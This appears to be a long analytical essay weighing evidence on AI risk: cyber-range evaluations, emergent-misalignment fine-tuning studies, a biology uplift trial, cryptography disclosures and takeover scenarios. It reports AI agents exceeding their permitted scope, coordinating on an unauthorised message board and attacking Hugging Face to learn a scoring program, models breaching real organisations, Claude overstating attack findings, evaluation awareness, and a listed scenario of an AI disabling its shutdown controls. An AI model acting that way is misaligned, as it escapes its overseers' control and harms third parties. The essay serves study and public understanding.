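AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The best models in the earlier study had averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of Cooling Tower's 7 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, although Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an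 earlier AISI count of 2 in 10.

With only ten attempts, a score of 3 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 may be partly luck. Luck can't explain the longer trend, in which GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps and a model announced 20 months later completed entire attacks.

AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for an attacker to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

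| Model | Range | Runs that finished the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

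The 11 excludes one run that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of winning 12 times out of 12, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate under these conditions is probably above 78%.

The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for its fastest run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

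### Missing defences

The Last Ones has no security staff, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also gave the models access to the network and told them to attack. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, and said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

Some of these objections don't apply to Zero Energy, which had automated protection on its machines. But nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. Help Net Security lists further gaps. AISI turned off one of Windows's own protections because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network had no cloud services and no real users. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. A configuration error also let the models reach internal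 systems they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

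AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post. The phrase fairly describes what the models can do with more tokens, better tools or a human guide. But it would be misleading as a prediction of success against real companies, because a security team might stop an attack that worked on a network with no defenders.

Zero Energy barely tested evasion, and a separate evaluation suggests that this matters a good deal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests models' attack skills, found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. It scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was far better than the older model at breaking into Zero Energy.

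Some attackers won't face safeguards, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The fact that safeguards were disabled in testing is therefore a weaker reason for comfort. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open model it had tested at the time, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 100-million-token run with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, about half as much as with Opus 4.6. The model still stalled well before the end of The Last Ones, and AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's jump in performance.

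### Where more computation stops helping

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, finds that the success rate on short cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In the post's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points.

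At that rate, reaching 60% would take another 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 billion tokens. At 85 cents per million tokens, the attempt would cost about $2,000. That makes more arithmetic an expensive way to improve a model's success rate, but a criminal who expects to steal a million dollars could still find it worthwhile. The trend can't continue indefinitely, since a success rate can't exceed 100%.

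A small token budget can make a model look weaker than it is. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and no model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a budget of 2.5 million tokens lets the best models do, with 80% reliability, cyber tasks that take an expert about 2 hours, and that 50 million tokens lets them do tasks that take about 14 hours. A sceptic who cites a low score should therefore check whether the token budget limited the result.

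Extra computation helps much less on some other tasks. McFadyen and her colleagues gave models far more tokens than usual on tests of medicine, mathematics, programming and general expertise. All the non-cyber gains below are averages across six models, with ± figures showing how much they varied.

| Test | Budget raised from | To | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 tokens | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
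| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |

The two programming tests started from large budgets, so their small gains mostly mean that models had already used the tokens that helped. On HealthBench, by contrast, the budget grew more than 600-fold and the scores hardly moved. Nearly every run ended because the model kept giving much the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens.

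McFadyen and colleagues think extra computation helps when a model can use it to search, check its work and revise. Their results on Humanity's Last Exam support this. Models gained 15.5 points when the software told them whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 when it didn't. (The cyber tests also told models when they had succeeded.)

An attack on a computer provides plenty of feedback of this kind, because the attacker usually finds out within seconds whether a password works. Medical advice gives no such signal during the conversation, and a laboratory experiment may take days to fail. More arithmetic is therefore likely to increase the danger from cyberattacks sooner than the danger from biology. Even on tests where models are improving overall, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

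### The same arithmetic with different weights

Developers often adapt a finished model to a job by training it further on a few thousand examples, a process called fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness and no warning about it.

The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what to do when bored. It gave harmful or hostile answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, and some of these answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost none. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when misaligned behaviour spreads from a narrow task to unrelated ones.

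Two control conditions narrowed down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. Another model was fine-tuned on code with the same weaknesses, but the users in its training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. It also gave almost no misaligned answers. The misalignment seems to have come from training on examples that gave insecure code to users who hadn't asked for it.

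Later researchers often freeze the original weights and train an added component called an adapter, which takes less computation and shows how small the change in the weights can be. In the simplest kind, called rank-1, training sets one column of numbers, b, and one row of numbers, a. The new weight in row i and column j is the old weight plus s × b_i × a_j, where s is a fixed scaling factor. The toy model's change from 0.8 to 0.2 has this form, with the column (0, 1, 0), the row (0, -0.6) and a scaling factor of 1.

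A matrix with 6,144 rows and 6,144 columns has about 37.7 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 12,288 trained numbers, or 0.03% as many. Adding the adapter to the matrix doesn't change the matrix's size, so the chip does the same number of multiplications per token as before.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used adapters of this kind on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. Their dataset contained 6,000 financial questions, each with one risky and one safe answer. At regular intervals during training, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

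Training on the risky advice caused a sharp rise in misaligned answers, as in the earlier work. Training on forty examples of safe advice then seemed to reverse this and protect the model against a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again. They concluded that the effect is real but brittle and depends on superficial features of the data.

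Brittleness is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning flips a deep switch between good and evil. It gives less support to the hope that models are predictable, because a developer may not notice that one set of answers is longer than another.

*Position* (2026) makes a more damaging criticism, arguing that research of this kind needs stronger evidence. Its experiment fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual preferences. Of the models' coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.88%) counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on a taste for scatological material. An earlier study had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code.

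A rate of 4% or 5% is therefore weak evidence that malicious training data had any special effect. The same doubt doesn't apply to the 20% that Betley and his colleagues found in GPT-4o, because their controls stayed close to zero. The rates in *Position* also leave out incoherent answers. Each model gave 1,200 answers in total, and counting the incoherent ones as harmless would lower the two rates to 4.5% and 3.9%.

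*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues against measuring misalignment with a single percentage, because the figure changes with the judge, the cut-off score and the questions, and can make a less able model look like a more hostile one. The study measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates behaved quite differently, and that some models with low overall rates had changed greatly in particular behaviours. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found the effect broad but uneven. They also found signs that the effect could be predicted, because a model's internal numbers for a question before fine-tuning gave information about how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

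The training method may matter too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares training adapters with retraining all the weights of a larger Qwen model, and describes the effect in its title as "method-conditional". It repeats the comparison of insecure with secure code and adds 7,049 matched pairs of bad and good medical advice.

A model can give similar answers without any change to its weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers put eight examples of harmful financial advice into a model's input. About 32% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when they presented the examples as demonstrations, compared with fewer than 1% when they presented the same content as documents. With harmful advice about sports, the figures were about 34% and 1%. Each figure comes from up to 640 answers, and the gap remained about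 30 percentage points when they counted every incoherent answer as harmless.

These experiments are good evidence that knowing a model's operations is not enough to know its behaviour. They are much weaker evidence of danger. A hostile answer to a bored user does little harm by itself, and Rao and colleagues found no strong effect on a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The experiments also gave the models no tools and nothing to attack. Still, the results give developers a reason to retest the whole model after a narrow change, particularly when the model can take actions as well as produce text.

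### Novices in a laboratory

The best public test of whether a model helps people with dangerous biology is a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

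The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.24 to 2.62), so the trial could not rule out that models more than double a novice's chances.

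The tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. This method uses more of the data, but they chose it after seeing the results. They estimated that a language model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they put the probability that language models help at least a little at 85.5%.

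The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, though this difference too fell just short of statistical significance. The models seem to have helped people start the work and get further, but not finish it.

Participants' opinions suggest a reason, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over six weeks, the people with models came to find them less useful, while the people without them increasingly believed that models would have helped. In the chat records, models often gave wrong answers on one technical task, and a novice may not recognise such errors. Heavier use of the models also didn't predict success on the cell-growing task.

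This result supports the sceptics who say that text on a screen is a long way from a weapon. It also gives a direct estimate of the marginal risk that Casado asks about, at least for this kind of person and these models. But parts of the work were easier than in a real plot, because the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The trial may also have understated how much a model could help a more skilled user. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

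AI companies had already reached more cautious conclusions from other evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain weapons of mass destruction. In Anthropic's own trial, people who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

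Anthropic measured the quality of a written plan, whereas Hong and her colleagues measured whether people could do the laboratory work. The two results are compatible because a model can improve the plan a great deal and the work only slightly. A high score for a written plan is therefore a poor substitute for a laboratory test.

The trial's models are now well over a year old. AISI's cyber ranges went from unsolved to solved in less time than that, so a null result from mid-2025 can't show that the models of late 2026 are harmless. The cyber results also can't show that newer models would help in a laboratory, because the novices struggled with hands-on work, which a cyber range doesn't involve.

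### From a test score to a loss

None of these experiments caused deaths or measurable financial losses. Using them to estimate the chance of a catastrophe requires assumptions about what the experimenters supplied or left out. AISI supplied the intention to attack and the initial network access, and left out most of the defenders, so its ranges mainly measure capability. They also don't measure how much damage would follow a successful break-in, because Zero Energy contains only one fictional company and no others for an attack like NotPetya to spread to.

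The laboratory trial compares two success rates on chosen tasks, but the danger also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how likely they are to succeed without help. Suppose 1,000 people attempt one each year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%. If a model made each person 1.42 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to about 13%, a serious increase. But if each person started with a 1 in 10 million chance, it would rise only from 0.01% to 0.014%. The trial can't show which starting chance is closer to the truth, and its ratio may not apply to a complete attack.

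Tests in which nothing goes wrong can't rule out rare misbehavior. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, we can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000, because a model that misbehaved at that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.997^1000) of passing. A product that handles a million sessions a day could misbehave in almost 3,000 of them and still have passed the test.

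OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a version of this problem. In a clarification on 9 September, the company wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should also consider its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, any number of successful runs could be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

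More testing reduces the statistical uncertainty, but it is expensive. Showing with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in a million runs would take about 3 million runs without any misbehavior. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that price, 3 million runs would cost about $500 million, and they would cover only the situations that the testers had thought to include.

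## What models have done in real systems

AISI used simulated networks, but some other tests of attack skills have ended in attacks on real computers whose owners had not agreed to take part. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and at the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. In an earlier case, spies deliberately used a model to carry out attacks. The known harm was very far from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

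### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to spy on about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

People chose the targets and connected Claude to hacking tools, most of them open-source programs that security testers already use. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from studying a network to attacking it. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It banned the accounts, warned the targets and contacted the authorities.

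Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but that figure depends heavily on how the work is counted. If a model sends 990 requests to a network and a person makes ten decisions, the model did 99% of the actions, but the person may have made every choice that mattered. The figure is more informative as a measure of labour saved. A group whose staff do only 10% to 20% of the work could run five to ten times as many campaigns with the same staff, provided the model's work is usable.

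Claude often overstated its findings, produced passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers were sceptical of the account. Dan Tentler, of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers were getting such good results from models that other users find frustrating. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could check against their own records. Anthropic also corrected its announcement within a day. It had first claimed that the model made thousands of requests per second, but the model had made thousands of requests in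 total, often several per second.

These criticisms weaken the claim about Claude's autonomy more than the claim that the campaign happened. They also matter for marginal risk, because if the attackers could have done the same work with the same tools and more staff, Claude saved them money but didn't give them a new ability.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked it a few days earlier. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the attacker was probably a swarm of its own agents. It published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports the same day.

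OpenAI's staff had started AI agents on an evaluation of cyber skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them exceeded their permitted scope by joining an attack on Hugging Face.

Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) went out of bounds. The agents could read each other's messages, so one agent's plan could have become hundreds of agents' plans. Statistically, the episode is closer to one large failure than to 700 independent ones, so the 58% doesn't show how often an agent of this kind goes out of bounds. The shared messages also make the episode more worrying, because a safety case that relied on several agents not failing together would have been wrong here.

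METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to find the answer key. Either way, they pursued a score by a route that no person had chosen, like the programming agent Soares described at the museum, which edits its tests. They could have done this without wanting to harm Hugging Face. The attack is still evidence against LeCun's argument that a machine would seek access or influence only if engineers built in that drive. It is unclear how strong this evidence is, because METR's investigation was brief and an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain its actions.

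The recorded harm is a break-in at one company. Axios reported that OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks. The break-in resembles a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, one kind of incident listed in California's SB 53, but the recorded damage is far below the law's threshold.

### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic made its own disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model) had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 also ended up on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install code, and ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

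A sceptic can fairly put much of the blame on people. They supplied two of the four variables that determine risk, intent by designing an evaluation in which the models were meant to attack something, and access through a misconfiguration. The breaches are therefore poor evidence that a model would attack anyone unprompted. They are better evidence of capability, because the models got into systems that nobody had built for the test.

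NotPetya, which also spread through a software supplier, reached far more than fifteen systems. But the number of systems a bad package reaches depends largely on how many people install it before somebody removes it, so a low total in one case is weak evidence about the total in the next.

### Multiplication that is hard to reverse

The reports about encryption from late November and early December 2026 concern a different danger, which is that AI systems may discover mathematics that weakens the encryption protecting everybody's data, even if no agent ever breaks into anything itself.

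Public-key encryption lets people exchange secrets without first agreeing on a password. RSA, one of the most widely used kinds, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but working out the primes from their product is very hard.

In a toy version, a bank picks the primes 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get 33. It publishes 33 and a second number, 3, and keeps a third number, 7, secret. A customer who wants to send the number 4 raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The bank raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

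To find its secret number, the bank subtracted 1 from each of its primes, 3 and 11, and multiplied the results to get 2 × 10 = 20. It then chose 7 as the secret number because multiplying it by the public number, 3, gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. An eavesdropper knows 33 and the public number, but needs 20 to find 7, and must split 33 into its primes to get 20.

Splitting 33 into its prime factors is easy, but real keys are often 2,048 bits long, which is a number with 617 digits. Multiplying two 309-digit primes takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications by the method taught in schools, and a chip can do that almost instantly. Splitting the product back into its primes takes far longer. When researchers split a 250-digit number in 2020, it took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core.

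Nobody has proved that splitting large numbers into their prime factors must be slow, but every published method for ordinary computers is. Mario Gongora, a computer scientist at De Montfort University, explains in *Digital security* that Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve such problems far more efficiently. Experts expected the threat to come from quantum computers in the 2030s. An AI system that found a quick method for ordinary computers would bring it forward.

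The phrase "just math" offers especially little reassurance here, because a shortcut for factoring numbers would itself be mathematics. Unlike a recipe for a poison, it would need no laboratory, and anyone could copy it in seconds.

### What the NSA and the companies have confirmed

In late November, the Guardian reported experts' suspicions that AI companies were holding discoveries that could upset the security of banks and governments within months. According to UNN's summary of that report, *AI laboratories may be sitting on "bombshell" revelations capable of triggering chaos*, Scott Aaronson was virtually certain that companies had such discoveries because many sources he trusted had told him so. He and others thought the result could be a new way to break encryption or a proof that no shortcut for breaking it exists, which would make people's data safer.

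The results Anthropic published on 30 November concern the replacement for RSA, post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Some of its methods rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard in so many dimensions. Anthropic's model found a theoretical line of attack on lattices with extra structure. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company showed the work to the US government and a panel of outside cryptographers before publishing it. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Gongora adds that the attack would require an extraordinarily powerful quantum computer, which doesn't exist.

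Two days later, the NSA, the American agency that makes and breaks codes, issued a joint statement with two other US bodies responsible for cybersecurity. They confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes their judgment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

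On the same day, the NSA separately told operators of sensitive government networks that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, were "a significant threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents this as a disagreement among the agencies. Steve Povolny, of the security company Exabeam, told the magazine that the agencies were answering different questions. Attackers can store encrypted traffic now and read it once a method becomes available, so a weakness that nobody can exploit yet may still expose data sent today.

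His reading makes sense. Suppose a hospital takes five years to upgrade its systems, and its records need to stay private for 20 years. The last record it sends under the old system must stay secret until 25 years from now, so anyone who broke that system during those 25 years could expose records that should still be private. Delay can therefore be harmful even if the threat isn't immediate. According to ITPro, one report found that only 27% of companies were on track to make the necessary changes in time.

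An unnamed US official said the NSA was referring to a discovery other than Anthropic's lattice work, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried in Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official wouldn't name the companies involved. The account is consistent with the NSA's advice, which still directs people to the new standards, including those based on lattices.

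In its technical guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several methods, including some that protect websites, sign software and secure cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin note that the agency didn't describe those methods as broken, and that none is approved for US national security systems. The agency also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't be upgraded yet. It probably doesn't believe RSA is completely broken, because a fast general method for factoring numbers would make a 925-digit key little safer than a 617-digit one. But it could have written cautious guidance to avoid revealing what it knows.

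Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, gave a more alarming account. According to The Times of Israel's *‘Do not underestimate’: Tech giants issue urgent encryption warning* (2026), he wrote that he had been briefed, that "it's a big deal" and that he couldn't share all the details. Gongora reports that when somebody asked what was affected, Prince told them to assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, another common kind of public-key encryption. Cloudflare and seven other companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) backed a faster move to the new standards.

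The companies and the government have confirmed that the discoveries exist and that they want organisations to upgrade sooner. They haven't said which methods are affected, how badly, or how much of the work an AI system did without human help. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts see no evidence AI has cracked modern encryption. Tom's Guide's *Are your iPhone messages and bank accounts still safe?* also finds no public evidence of a broad break in everyday encryption.

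A real break in cryptography could plausibly cause a billion-dollar loss. Gongora points out that cryptography also proves that a bank's website belongs to the bank. An attacker who could forge the signatures on software could pass off malware as an official update. Even an unpublished discovery carries some risk, because it could be stolen. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises this concern about the AI companies, given their recent security failures.

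### How far to trust the incident record

Most of these cases are known mainly through developers, who decide what to publish. Anthropic could see GTG-1002 because the group ran Claude through Anthropic's service. A group that downloaded Kimi K3 and ran it on its own machines would leave the developer no such record. The public cases therefore over-represent models that run on their makers' servers, and some attacks with other models may look like ordinary hacking.

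The Hugging Face case has better support than the others because the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and outsiders then examined what had happened. But OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents, and Anthropic's earliest breach happened more than three months before the breaches became public. These delays raise doubts about supervision.

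Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Savage Minds' *Arsonists at the Party* compares AI companies to arsonists who offer to work with the fire brigade, and calls their promise to help everyone upgrade self-interested. Guyatt, technology correspondent for the broadcaster LBC, makes a milder complaint in *Why do AI companies always make their breakthroughs our problem?*. He says nobody would let a locksmith sell a gadget that opens every door and then tell the public to change its locks, and he asks whether the AI companies will pay for the new ones. But he credits them with briefing governments first.

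A company that sells AI gains from seeming to have a very powerful product, and GTG-1002 can serve as an advertisement for Claude as well as a warning about it. That motive is a much weaker explanation for disclosing the breaches, because a company hoping to sell agents to banks has little to gain from admitting that its models broke into strangers' computers. People with a product to sell also don't always exaggerate. Joseph Hall works for Quantum Secure Encryption, which stands to benefit from panic, but he told the Wall Street Journal that the government wasn't saying "it's broken; the sky is falling".

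The government's assessment is a partial but not independent check on the technology companies. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies reached it together with those companies. Until outside cryptographers can examine the undisclosed discoveries, the public has to rely partly on trust in judging how serious they are.

A columnist for the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie, who is usually sceptical, finds much talk of AI doom worthless and says companies use it as a selling point. But he takes the security warnings seriously because he thinks the danger comes from competent AI, whether or not it is conscious. His view is compatible with the argument that what an AI can do matters more than what it is made of.

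The evidence is also limited because the OpenAI and Anthropic agents were being tested on cyber skills, so their tasks already involved attacking computers. We can't directly estimate from these incidents how often an office agent asked to book travel would do anything similar. In the GTG-1002 campaign, which wasn't a test, people chose the purpose and targets.

The largest gap is that there is no agreed way to count incidents. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or 700, and GTG-1002 as one campaign, 30 attempts or a handful of successes. Gongora mentions that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, disclosed that AI had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, but "enabled" could mean anything from a better-written email to an operation like GTG-1002.

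Even a good count of failures wouldn't give a failure rate without a count of uses, and the companies haven't published figures that would let outsiders calculate that rate. As a hypothetical example, if Anthropic's first three breaches came from 10,000 comparable test runs, the rate would be 3 in 10,000, a thousand times higher than if they came from 10 million.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose agents capable of a serious attack have been in use for two years, and catastrophes occur independently at a constant average rate. If that rate were one a year, the chance of two years without a catastrophe would be about 14%. At one a decade, it would be about 82%. Two such years are therefore evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but they barely help us tell a risk of one catastrophe a decade from no risk at all.

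## Film plots and concrete pathways

None of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed came close to a catastrophe, so people who warn of one have to describe steps that haven't happened yet. Many critics suspect that those steps come from films. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer system turns on humanity and sends armed robots to hunt down the survivors. The critics say that people who warn about AI borrow the malice and the robots from these films but don't explain how a clever program would end up killing a population.

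This objection is stronger than "just math" because answering it requires a mechanism. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse should be able to name the part that will fail, because the power of the river alone is not enough reason to close the bridge.

### "How, exactly?"

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and posted that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by 2030. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, by the science writer Philip Ball (2026), reports that when CNN asked Coxon for a scenario, he pointed to the recent hack by OpenAI's model. Ball thought the interviewer should have replied, "so that's it? That's all you've got?"

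A month later, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* accused the industry of exploiting a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. He thinks critics should attack this framing instead of arguing about probabilities. For example, he dislikes reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", which make them sound like serial killers. He prefers the more mundane account of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She says that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that its staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

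Mitchell's account is a good reason to blame OpenAI rather than its software, but it isn't reassuring, because other companies also employ people who leave systems unsecured and stop monitoring them. Ball is right that a break-in at one company isn't a route to extinction. Coxon's answer is still relevant because it is evidence about the early steps of a possible route, though not about the later ones.

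Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the claims made for language models, accepts more of the premises than Ball does. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that AI is already doing harm and that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. But he argues that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need some way to kill every human, and says he has "never, ever seen" anyone from Coxon's camp explain how with any sophistication. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt he knows, but finds its chapters on extinction weak and unconvincing. He adds that such writers imagine a war between humans and machines while knowing nothing about how wars work, and that they constantly underestimate people.

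Neil Steinberg, a columnist for the Chicago Sun-Times, put the question to Google's Gemini. Steinberg, in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, reports that it gave four answers:

- An AI pursues a trivial goal and removes whatever gets in its way.
- An AI disables its own shutdown controls and takes over factories or laboratories.
- People use AI to design new pathogens.
- Society hands so many decisions to machines that a failure spreads through food supplies and basic infrastructure.

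In the first of these, Gemini wrote that the AI "neutralizes the obstacle", meaning humans. Steinberg asked, "Again, how?" The question is fair because "neutralizes" names the missing step without explaining it.

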